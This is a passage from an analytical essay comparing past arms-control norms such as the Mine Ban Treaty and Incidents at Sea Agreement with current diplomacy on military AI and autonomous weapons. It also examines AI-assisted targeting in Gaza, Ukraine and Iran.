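Even the United States, which has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, changed its conduct. According to CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024), it had used anti-personnel mines only once since 1991, in Afghanistan, and had neither made nor transferred any since 1997, even as the Defense Department insisted that it needed mines to defend South Korea. Just Security's *Undermining Norms* concludes that the United States had tacitly accepted the norm. According to E-International Relations' *Review*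 of his book, the political scientist Adam Bower similarly argues that non-members in general must engage with the expectations they officially reject, though some try to narrow the conditions under which the norm applies. Another possible explanation is that the American armed forces had plenty of other weapons and rarely had to hold a long front line.

That restraint has since weakened. The first Trump administration loosened American policy in 2020. In late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, despite its 1992 moratorium on exporting them. According to the campaign's latest survey, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), the Trump administration reversed limits on mine use in 2025, and American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines from the air in Iran in March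 2026. The treaty does not cover antivehicle mines. The White House has declined to comment.

Some members have also left. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia and Latvia had joined in the next two years, and Finland and Poland did not join until 2012 or later (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). All five joined when war with Russia seemed unlikely, and they gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason for leaving.

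An analysis on ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service, argues that the withdrawals mostly show determination and add little to these countries' defences. Poland's plans suggest that it also wants the weapons. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

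The mine ban treaty is hardest to leave during a war, when a state most wants to. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) says that a withdrawal takes effect after six months, provided the state is not in an armed conflict during that time. The Baltic states were at peace, so they gave notice and waited. Ukraine was already at war and instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. According to Responsible Statecraft, the other members formally declared that the treaty does not allow suspension. The campaign's 2026 survey nonetheless found Ukraine using and producing mines, including some that were 3D-printed and some dropped from drones. The rule gave other governments a clear basis for objecting, but it did not stop Ukraine, which was fighting an invasion.

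Most members of the land mine treaty have stayed in it. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts the membership at 162, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict. It also reports 6,929 casualties in 2025, but that total is a poor measure of whether members obey the treaty, because half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which don't belong to it. Many of the Syrian victims were civilians returning to land mined years earlier.

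### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going one, and its ships and aircraft often came dangerously close to American ones. The two countries held two rounds of talks, and on 25 May 1972 the US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed an agreement in Moscow. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* lists what it prohibited, including shining searchlights on the other side's ships and simulating attacks on them, such as by aiming guns or missile launchers. The navies also set up signals for captains to tell each other what they meant to do, and met annually to review complaints.

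Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from one hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement taking effect. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also describes a substantial fall over the first decade. These figures depend on what the navies chose to count. Relations between the two governments were also improving at the time, so incidents might have fallen without any special rules for ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* notes that Nixon and Brezhnev's Moscow summit also produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim limit on strategic arms.

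In September 1983, the month of Petrov's false alarm, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were about as bad as they had been since the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the procedure in the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out", and said that they did. This is one episode, told by one side, but it shows the procedure working at a time when good relations could not explain the result.

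The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not end deliberate provocation. Soviet warships bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. In April 2016 a Russian jet came within an estimated 30 feet of the destroyer *USS Donald Cook*, and two months later officials from both countries met in Naples and reaffirmed the agreement, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016). *Beyond Competition*, by the historian Yuan Zhang, uses American records to argue that each government wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited its own strategy, and that the agreement only changed the form of their confrontation.

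Both accounts could be right. Two navies can remain rivals while making it less likely that a captain opens fire because he misread a manoeuvre. The larger weakness of these agreements is their omissions. The United States insisted that the rules exclude encounters between submarines, where secrecy mattered most. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Safety at Sea*, a later maritime agreement between the United States and China reused many of the 1972 provisions but omitted the signals between ships. Officials had to fill that gap through a separate multilateral effort. The equivalent agreement for drones that Horowitz proposes would probably have similar omissions.

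### The Safe Schools Declaration

Armies often use schools as barracks, weapons stores or firing positions, which endangers pupils and makes the building a target. The Safe Schools Declaration, which Norway opened for endorsement in Oslo in May 2015, is a political commitment to limit the practice. Endorsing states promise to include a set of guidelines in their military policy as far as possible, collect data on attacks on schools and military use of them, and meet regularly to review progress.

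By February 2026, 123 states had endorsed the declaration, including the United States but not China, India, Israel or Russia. Britain at first refused to endorse it, on the grounds that the guidelines did not mirror the language of the laws of war, but did so in 2018.

The Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack, which campaigned for the Safe Schools Declaration, tracks reported military use of schools and universities. It found that reported cases fell by more than half between 2015 and 2018 among states that endorsed the declaration in 2015. Most political commitments have no comparable figure. Some governments also changed their military rules.

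Other things could have caused the same fall. Fighting may have died down in a few badly affected countries, or moved away from towns with schools. Observers may have lost access to places where soldiers were still using classrooms. Governments may also have endorsed the declaration after an unusually bad year, in which case the next few years would probably have been better anyway. A stronger test would compare endorsing states with similar non-endorsing states where fighting was equally intense. Even then, the governments most willing to sign might be those that already meant to change.

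### Do landmine methods suit autonomous weapons?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched in 2013, borrowed much of its approach from the landmine campaign. It called for a treaty banning a kind of weapon, and argued that the weapon could not tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that this objection would no longer hold if someone built a machine that could make the distinction. They would rather argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

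In 2020 the same two political scientists compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines, and found further problems. Anyone can recognise a landmine, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon, use for one task, and switch off for the next. Autonomous weapons leave no characteristic injury, so campaigners have no equivalent of a photograph of an amputee. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which lets governments that oppose a ban call the discussion premature.

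Instead of a ban, they proposed a duty to keep weapons under human control, which would not require negotiators to list forbidden machines. They also advised against leaving the CCW, as the landmine campaign had done, because only thirty states supported a ban at the time and no government had taken the lead as Canada did on landmines. They suggested pressing the CCW to decide by majority vote, though the negotiations have changed since then.

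The campaign had already accepted part of this criticism, because its treaty proposals included a duty of human control. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic based on the experience of disarmament campaigners, gives a broader answer. It advises campaigners to adapt their messages, partners and tactics to a harsher political climate while keeping the same principles. This defends humanitarian disarmament in general but does not settle whether it suits a weapon with no recognisable shape.

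Rosert and Sauer's remedies have weaknesses too. CCW members can outvote a state that opposes a treaty, but they cannot make it join, so a majority vote might produce something like the landmine treaty, which the states with the strongest militaries have not joined. The argument from dignity concerns people killed by machines, so it gives a government no particular reason to slow down a decision-support system or to explain itself when a drone crosses a border by mistake.

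### How far the cases carry over to AI

The table compares the cases on what made each norm easier or harder to keep. The entries are rough judgements.

| Conduct | Can outsiders see a breach? | How common was it beforehand? | How much did the strongest militaries want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons | Unmistakably | Two bombs in 1945 | Greatly as a threat, less for actual use |
| Blinding soldiers with lasers | Usually, from the injuries | Very rare | Little |
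| Laying anti-personnel mines | Often, though not always who laid them | Very common | Moderately |
| Threatening manoeuvres at sea | Yes, by the other crew | Common | Somewhat |
| Occupying schools | Yes, by people nearby | Common | Little |
| Letting software select targets | Rarely | Already in use | Greatly |

States can agree to give up a weapon even after long use. Armies had laid mines for generations before most states gave them up. But in all five earlier cases, somebody could usually see the prohibited act or its results, which is seldom possible with software. The strongest militaries also want AI more than they wanted blinding lasers or mines. Giving up one AI product would not remove the technology, because militaries use the same methods to sort intelligence, plan supplies and recognise tanks.

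This most weakens the case for a ban on autonomous weapons modelled on the landmine treaty. Such a ban might still influence states that don't join, as the landmine treaty did for years. But the withdrawals from that treaty suggest that governments facing an invasion would quickly reconsider, and autonomous weapons would be most tempting in that kind of war.

Narrower rules have a better precedent in the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which great powers could accept more easily because it still allowed laser rangefinders and guidance systems. A rule that only humans may order a nuclear launch could work similarly, because it would leave nearly all other military uses of AI untouched. Violations would be harder to detect than blinding injuries, though, so the rule's strength would depend more on whether each government saw automated launch orders as a danger to itself.

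The Incidents at Sea Agreement is most useful as a model for preventing accidents. Its rules applied to movements that the other side could watch, and a naval drone's movements are as visible as a destroyer's. But in 1972 each ship had a captain who could read a signal and change course. A drone would need to recognise the signal, or someone ashore would have to receive it in time and still be able to control the drone. The agreement would also be less help to a government trying to learn why a drone had turned, since the drone's owner might not know.

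### The norms that failed

Researchers tend to study norms that lasted more than those that soon failed. In 1899 states meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". Several great powers declined to renew it in 1907, and German airships were bombing London by 1915. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that, except in limited circumstances, submarines must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

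Aircraft and submarines may be better comparisons for military AI than landmines are. Both were new, had many uses, and became more valuable as armed forces learned to use them. Obeying the submarine rule also meant giving up surprise, which gave submarines most of their advantage. Limits on AI that slowed a force down in combat would face the same difficulty.

Other proposed norms never led to an agreement. Some campaigners opposed depleted uranium ammunition, for example, but the largest humanitarian organisations did not take up the issue and no negotiations followed.

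Studying only successes can make a method look more effective than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that campaigners and governments proposed 40 weapons norms and 8 succeeded. Large public campaigns supported 6 of the 8 successes and 24 of the 32 failures. The success rate was therefore 20% both with a campaign (6 of 30) and without one (2 of 10), so the campaigns made no visible difference. Someone who studied only the successes would see that most had a campaign and conclude that campaigns matter.

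Nobody has a complete list of proposed weapons norms, so their real success rates cannot be calculated. Comparing the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against lasers and landmines has the same limitation, because both earlier campaigns succeeded. The comparison can be used to identify features the current campaign lacks, such as a leading government or a recognisable injury, but not to estimate how often campaigns with those features failed anyway.

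## What states have promised on military AI since 2023

Governments have made public promises about military AI at a series of summits, in a US-led declaration, in United Nations votes, and in talks between Washington and Beijing. None of these promises is legally binding. A norm is not forming in the way Finnemore and Sikkink describe, with more governments accepting it each year and the critical states among them. Most governments still vote for limits on military AI at the United Nations, but the United States and China have stopped endorsing the summit documents, and the United States now votes with Russia against a kind of resolution it used to support.

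### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea led the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, armed forces, companies and researchers. Each summit has ended with a political commitment that governments could endorse.

The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a "Call to Action" that required very little. It invited states to write national strategies for responsible military AI, affirmed that humans should remain responsible for decisions, and supported training courses and research to improve understanding of the technology. It also warned that armed forces that adopted AI too slowly might fall behind, so a government could endorse it while speeding up its programmes.

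The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* counts twenty actions in it, covering the effects of military AI on peace, its responsible use, and future rules. Under the Blueprint, military personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs, which few could do without training. States also agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Just Security, that was the main reason China refused to endorse the Blueprint.

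The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was meant to turn principles into practice. Its "Pathways to Action" contains the plainest request for training. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, lists training and education for people who operate military AI among the document's twenty principles, along with risk assessments, robust testing and clear chains of command. Governments also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", and each government decides what that excludes.

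An expert commission set up by the Dutch government made five main recommendations before the summit. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school, finds only two in the final document. States left out the proposals for a permanent forum for dialogue, a network of experts, and a binding agreement on human control of nuclear launches. The document did not mention human control over nuclear use. China had objected to that language in Seoul, but it still did not sign after the language was removed.

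| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | No | No |

Reports disagree about whether China endorsed the 2023 text in the first row. RSIS says it did. Dawn treats the first two summits together and says that around 60 nations, excluding China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". The Seoul document was titled a blueprint, so Dawn's description fits Seoul but not The Hague. Reuters reported in February 2023 that China was among more than 60 signatories.

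The number of states endorsing the A Coruña declaration is still growing. RSIS counted 40 three weeks after the summit, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45. The list includes three nuclear powers (Britain, France and Pakistan) and Ukraine, which is using drones heavily in its war. Poland and the three Baltic states, which had just left or were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, are not on it, though Finland is.

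The fall remains when late signatures are excluded. By the end of the Seoul summit, about 60 of the more than 90 countries present (roughly two-thirds) had endorsed the Blueprint. By the end of the A Coruña summit, 35 of 85 (41%) had endorsed that summit's document.

Delegates told Reuters tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, thought some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". RSIS also said the summit took place months late and lost momentum.

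If Afina is right, the lower count is partly good news, because 45 governments that accept specific duties may matter more than 60 that accept vague ones. But the text became more specific at about the same time as the United States withdrew its support, so the counts cannot show which change led fewer governments to accept the text.

It is unclear whether REAIM will hold a fourth summit. The director of the UN's disarmament research institute said in A Coruña that REAIM was at a turning point and that its work now had to fit with growing UN processes (UNIDIR, 2026).

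### The Political Declaration

The US State Department launched its Political Declaration at the first REAIM summit and published a revised version in November 2023. About sixty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

The declaration is more like a set of instructions for defence ministries than the summit documents are. Endorsing states agree to review new systems for compliance with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their working lives. They also agree to build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch systems off. Personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, should receive enough training to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is unusual in naming the error that an officer in Petrov's position would need to avoid. The training provision rests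 on the assumption that training reduces automation bias, which researchers have tested in experiments.

The first version of the Political Declaration also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the revised version left this out. The Seoul summit's document included a similar call, which was dropped from the document of the A Coruña summit. A promise about nuclear weapons seems hard to retain in a document meant to attract many signatures, even when few governments openly argue for giving up human control.

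States that endorsed the declaration held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, where officials could compare what they were doing. Just Security reports that this process stopped after the change of administration in Washington in 2025. The declaration still exists, but without meetings, a government that has done nothing about training no longer has to admit this to the others.

In January 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, promised in an AI strategy to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The strategy allows the armed forces to use AI for "any lawful use", so the laws of war still apply. Political commitments are meant to add to the law, for example by setting a standard for training, though a defender of the strategy could say that the laws of war are enough.

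### Votes in the General Assembly

UN General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states. The Assembly's First Committee, which is open to all 193 member states, votes on them in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on three resolutions about AI and weapons. The one on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

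That resolution mainly arranged a three-day informal meeting. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). American diplomats said the new text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global control of the technology. They objected to what the meeting might lead to, since the meeting itself would not have limited any American weapon.

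UN members met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered measures ranging from information exchanges to a binding ban on AI in targeting. Russia's representative opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that the talks should continue, but not on which topics they should cover.

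The resolution on AI in nuclear command and control received much less support, passing by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

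In 2022 Britain, France and the United States publicly promised to keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear use, so opposing the Assembly's demand does not necessarily mean wanting machines to launch missiles. The demand covered whole command and communications systems, not only the decision to fire, and it also mentioned eliminating nuclear weapons. A government could object to either of these, or to non-nuclear states setting terms for its arsenal, and still insist that a human decide whether to fire. A recorded vote does not show which of these reasons a government had.

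The Assembly has voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, so these resolutions are the most useful for following opinion over time. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

The committee figures for the last two years come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2024 figures for the full Assembly come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024).

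Small changes in the number of yes votes mean little because attendance varies. Yes votes rose from 156 in November 2025 to 164 in December, but the number of states voting also rose by eight, from 169 to 177. The Assembly's yes votes fell from 166 in 2024 to 164 in 2025, even though their share of all votes cast rose from 90% to 93%.

In 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the resolution. A year later, Burundi, Israel and the United States joined them, and China abstained. Which states voted against it matters more than the vote totals, because losing US support for a norm on autonomous weapons far outweighs gaining the support of several states that have no such weapons.

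In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution, with 163 states in favour, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2025 resolution had asked states to finish preparing elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The International Committee of the Red Cross describes the new one as a call to negotiate an instrument. About as many governments as before therefore supported a stronger request, which is the best evidence in the voting record that the norm is developing. A negotiated instrument could restrict some autonomous weapons and permit others, so the vote does not mean that 163 governments want a complete ban, although some headlines suggested this.

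### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and since 2017 they have done so through a group of governmental experts open to all members.

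On 5 September 2026 the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the foreign minister of the Netherlands, which chaired the talks, announcing consensus among 128 states. The experts left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews.

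Under the agreed approach, states would prohibit weapons that are completely beyond human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, which carries a report by the German technology site heise, says that the elements do not include provisions on whether a system is traceable, predictable and reliable. They also do not cover AI that recommends targets to people, such as the systems Israel has used in Gaza. A treaty based on these elements would therefore not address cases where an officer accepts bad advice from a decision-support system.

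The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for the Review Conference they hold every five years. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026), they argued that years of expert discussion had already identified what a treaty needed, and that armies were adopting the weapons in the meantime.

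Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, gave a personal account of the week in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). He said Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's speaking rights, and the members never formally adopted an agenda. He also said many delegations saw the EU as hypocritical for speaking forcefully about Ukraine but saying little about Gaza or Iran. The members had to meet informally and could not review how well states were following existing rules on mines, incendiary weapons and lasers.

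After negotiating through the last night, the delegations instructed the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They cared about the verb because "negotiate" would have implied drafting a treaty. Rauf said Russia also insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The experts are to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take.

HeadTopics reports that Russia, the United States and Israel oppose binding rules, and that the United States wanted the new mandate to last five years. Advocacy groups say Russia and the United States want to develop these weapons without restrictions. In earlier sessions, Russia instead argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient, and American delegations argued that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians, in which case a badly drafted ban might lead to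 more deaths. The American argument is reasonable for some weapons, such as a missile that breaks off its attack when it detects a civilian vehicle, but it is much weaker for a weapon whose operator cannot predict its behaviour.

The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In August it had joined the United Nations in asking for urgent rules, as reported in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). After the conference it said that states had missed an opportunity and must find a way to act on the vote by 163 states. The Red Cross has good reason to want predictability, since a commander who does not know what a weapon will attack cannot judge beforehand whether the attack is lawful.

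Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Anews quoted her as saying that the path to one was "still open". Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, regarded the two-year limit as a success in itself. Germany has said it is ready to negotiate a binding protocol but does not rule out supporting another mandate that everyone can accept.

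Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty during the week-long conference. This is well below the 163 that voted for the General Assembly resolution, partly because many states in the Assembly do not belong to the CCW. Some CCW members may also be willing to vote for negotiations but not to put diplomatic effort into them.

If the experts fail in 2028, treaty supporters could turn to the General Assembly, which does not require consensus, or organise their own conference, as Norway did in the "Oslo Process" that led to the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. The one advantage of waiting for the CCW is that any rule it produces will have the consent of Russia and the United States. But both have shown that they will use the consensus rule to weaken the text first. A separate treaty could be much stricter, but would probably begin without either country.

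### Promises between the United States and China

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two months earlier, China had refused to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, largely because it contained similar language. The Chinese government evidently found the idea easier to accept in a bilateral statement than in a document from a summit of mostly American allies.

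AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the American and Chinese leaders agreed easily on human control of nuclear weapons because neither would ever have considered giving that control to a machine. China's command system reserves nuclear authority for the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone. American leaders would face a public outcry if they handed it to a machine, and Congress had called for a human in the loop.

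The objection is persuasive about the present. It also means the statement gave each side little information about the other, because a government that was secretly careless about AI could have signed it just as easily. The statement might be more useful later, if warning times shorten and an adviser proposes automating part of the response. Opponents could then cite the head of state's public promise, though a later president might not feel bound by it.

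The larger gap is that the statement doesn't cover AI's influence on the human who decides. Suppose an AI system filters the satellite data, estimates that an attack is 95% likely, and ranks three responses for a president who has six minutes to choose. Both governments have kept their promise because a human makes the decision, but the president may still be acting on the system's error. AI Frontiers expresses more concern about dangers of this kind, including misperception and weapons that leave leaders less time to think.

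In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announcement called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and described a channel for "SI incidents". China's announcement used "AI" in both places (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

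On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of 18 and 19 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. However, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

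A channel like this requires more of the two governments than the nuclear statement did, since each would have to tell a rival about its own failures. It could help in both of the games described earlier, but the announced wording does not define an "incident". The term would probably cover a commercial AI system that broke into a foreign company's computers, but might not cover a naval drone that lost its link and turned towards a destroyer, if officials treated that as a military matter for other channels. Washington and Beijing would need something like the detailed rules and annual reviews of the Incidents at Sea Agreement before an officer could rely on the channel during a crisis.

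### Is the norm spreading, splitting or weakening?

Whether support has passed Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of states depends partly on what counts as adopting a norm. If a vote in the General Assembly is enough, 163 states, or 84% of the members, have accepted that there should be negotiated rules on autonomous weapons. Yet the states that matter most have not followed, and the United States has moved in the opposite direction. If adoption means endorsing specific duties for a state's own armed forces, the 45 states on the A Coruña list are only 23% of the members, and fewer than the number for Seoul.

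States are therefore best described as splitting over military AI. A large group of mostly smaller and middle powers wants stricter rules. Russia still opposes them, and the United States, once a leading sponsor of voluntary standards, now does too. China is harder to classify. It accepted human control of nuclear use in a statement with Biden, abstained on autonomous weapons, and neither opposed nor abstained on the general resolution on military AI. Positions also vary by subject, since governments that reject almost every new rule on targeting will still say that a person should decide on nuclear war.

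A country's vote on military AI is weak evidence of how its armed forces use the technology. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025 because government policy had changed, but its officers did not change how they used the technology in the week of the second vote. Votes in favour have the same limitation, since a state can support the resolutions while buying autonomous drones.

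The reasons governments give for their votes can be more informative than the votes themselves, as they were when the United States defended its landmines in Korea. In 2025 American diplomats defended their vote by attacking global governance, but they did not claim that machines should be free to decide whom to kill. A year later Bessent still promised to keep human judgment in command. The United States has rejected supervision by other states more clearly than it has rejected human control, but its adversaries cannot check that humans are in control without some of that supervision.

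## What armed forces and AI companies have done in recent wars

The wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran give some evidence of how armed forces use AI. Israel and the United States say that people still decide what to attack. Critics mostly accept that a person gives the final approval, but dispute how much that approval means when software has already picked the target.

### Gaza

Israel's army has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says the army used them to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. The systems process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

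The Israeli army says its analysts must check each target independently. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published a report based on interviews with six intelligence officers. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender flagged, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The army rejected this account and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

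Kahn and colleagues think the claim that analysts reviewed targets in seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike under the army's rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and don't address the rest of the controversy, so it isn't a full rebuttal. If they are right, the commanders who set the threshold bear more of the responsibility and hurried analysts bear less, but a wrongly flagged person is in no less danger.

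The time analysts spend on each review limits how many errors they can find. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. One analyst could review the whole list in under six hours at 20 seconds per person, but would need 500 hours at half an hour per person. Outsiders cannot tell which pace is closer to what happened in Gaza, because they have no logs of how long analysts took, what other intelligence they consulted, or how many names they rejected.

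### Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use the Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems to combine battlefield sensor data, search it and get recommendations. They have also used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. The Belfer Center says this helped them carry out precise long-range strikes when they liberated Kherson in 2022. Targets at the front are mostly troops, guns and vehicles, so a wrong recommendation there is less likely to kill a family at home than one about a suspected fighter in a city.

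Jamming cuts the link between a pilot and a drone, so both sides in the war in Ukraine have fitted some drones with software that keeps following a target after the link is lost. Such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon system only if it can also pick a new target after losing the one its pilot chose. *Beyond Killer Robots* describes autonomous drones and ground robots as an important feature of Ukraine's defence, but people often use "autonomous" for drones whether or not they can pick a new target.

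Ukraine has endorsed the A Coruña document, while Russia maintains that existing law is sufficient. Neither position offers much guidance on what a drone should do when it loses its link to the pilot. Wreckage rarely shows whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and engineers on either side can change the program within days. Enemy jamming also creates most of the pressure to make drones autonomous. An army that required a working link for every attack would lose many of its drones, so a norm of human control would be hard to maintain under these conditions.

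### Iran

In the US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026, American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. They relied on the Maven Smart System, which uses machine learning to find and identify targets in images and other data. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people using Maven before the war had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. They also cite reports that US Central Command used Maven against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes, instead of the hours or days it once took.

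Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. In 2020 the department adopted five principles for AI. One of them, traceability, calls for training the people who operate it. During the Iran conflict, the US military confirmed that it was using AI and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

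*Beyond Killer Robots* notes that reports of civilian casualties reinforced concerns about AI-supported targeting. These reports do not establish that AI caused the deaths. A building may have been on a target list because of old intelligence, a missile may have missed, or an officer may have expected civilian deaths and judged them proportionate. Outsiders would need the record of each strike to determine what happened.

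The pace could have caused more deaths even if Maven made no individual decision worse. An army that attacks ten times as many targets with the same error rate makes ten times as many mistakes, though it can truthfully report that its accuracy has not fallen. Replacing 2,000 staff with twenty also leaves fewer people who might notice an error in the target list.

### Why careful review leaves few traces

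Secrecy hides good conduct as well as bad. When an officer rejects an AI system's mistaken recommendation to strike, no strike takes place and no journalist hears about it. A mistaken strike may leave bodies, witnesses and video, though AI-generated footage of these wars has made video harder to trust.

Suppose outsiders count ten mistaken strikes in a month, all of them on targets that software recommended. That number depends on two things they cannot see:

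mistaken strikes = wrong recommendations × share of them that reviewers miss.

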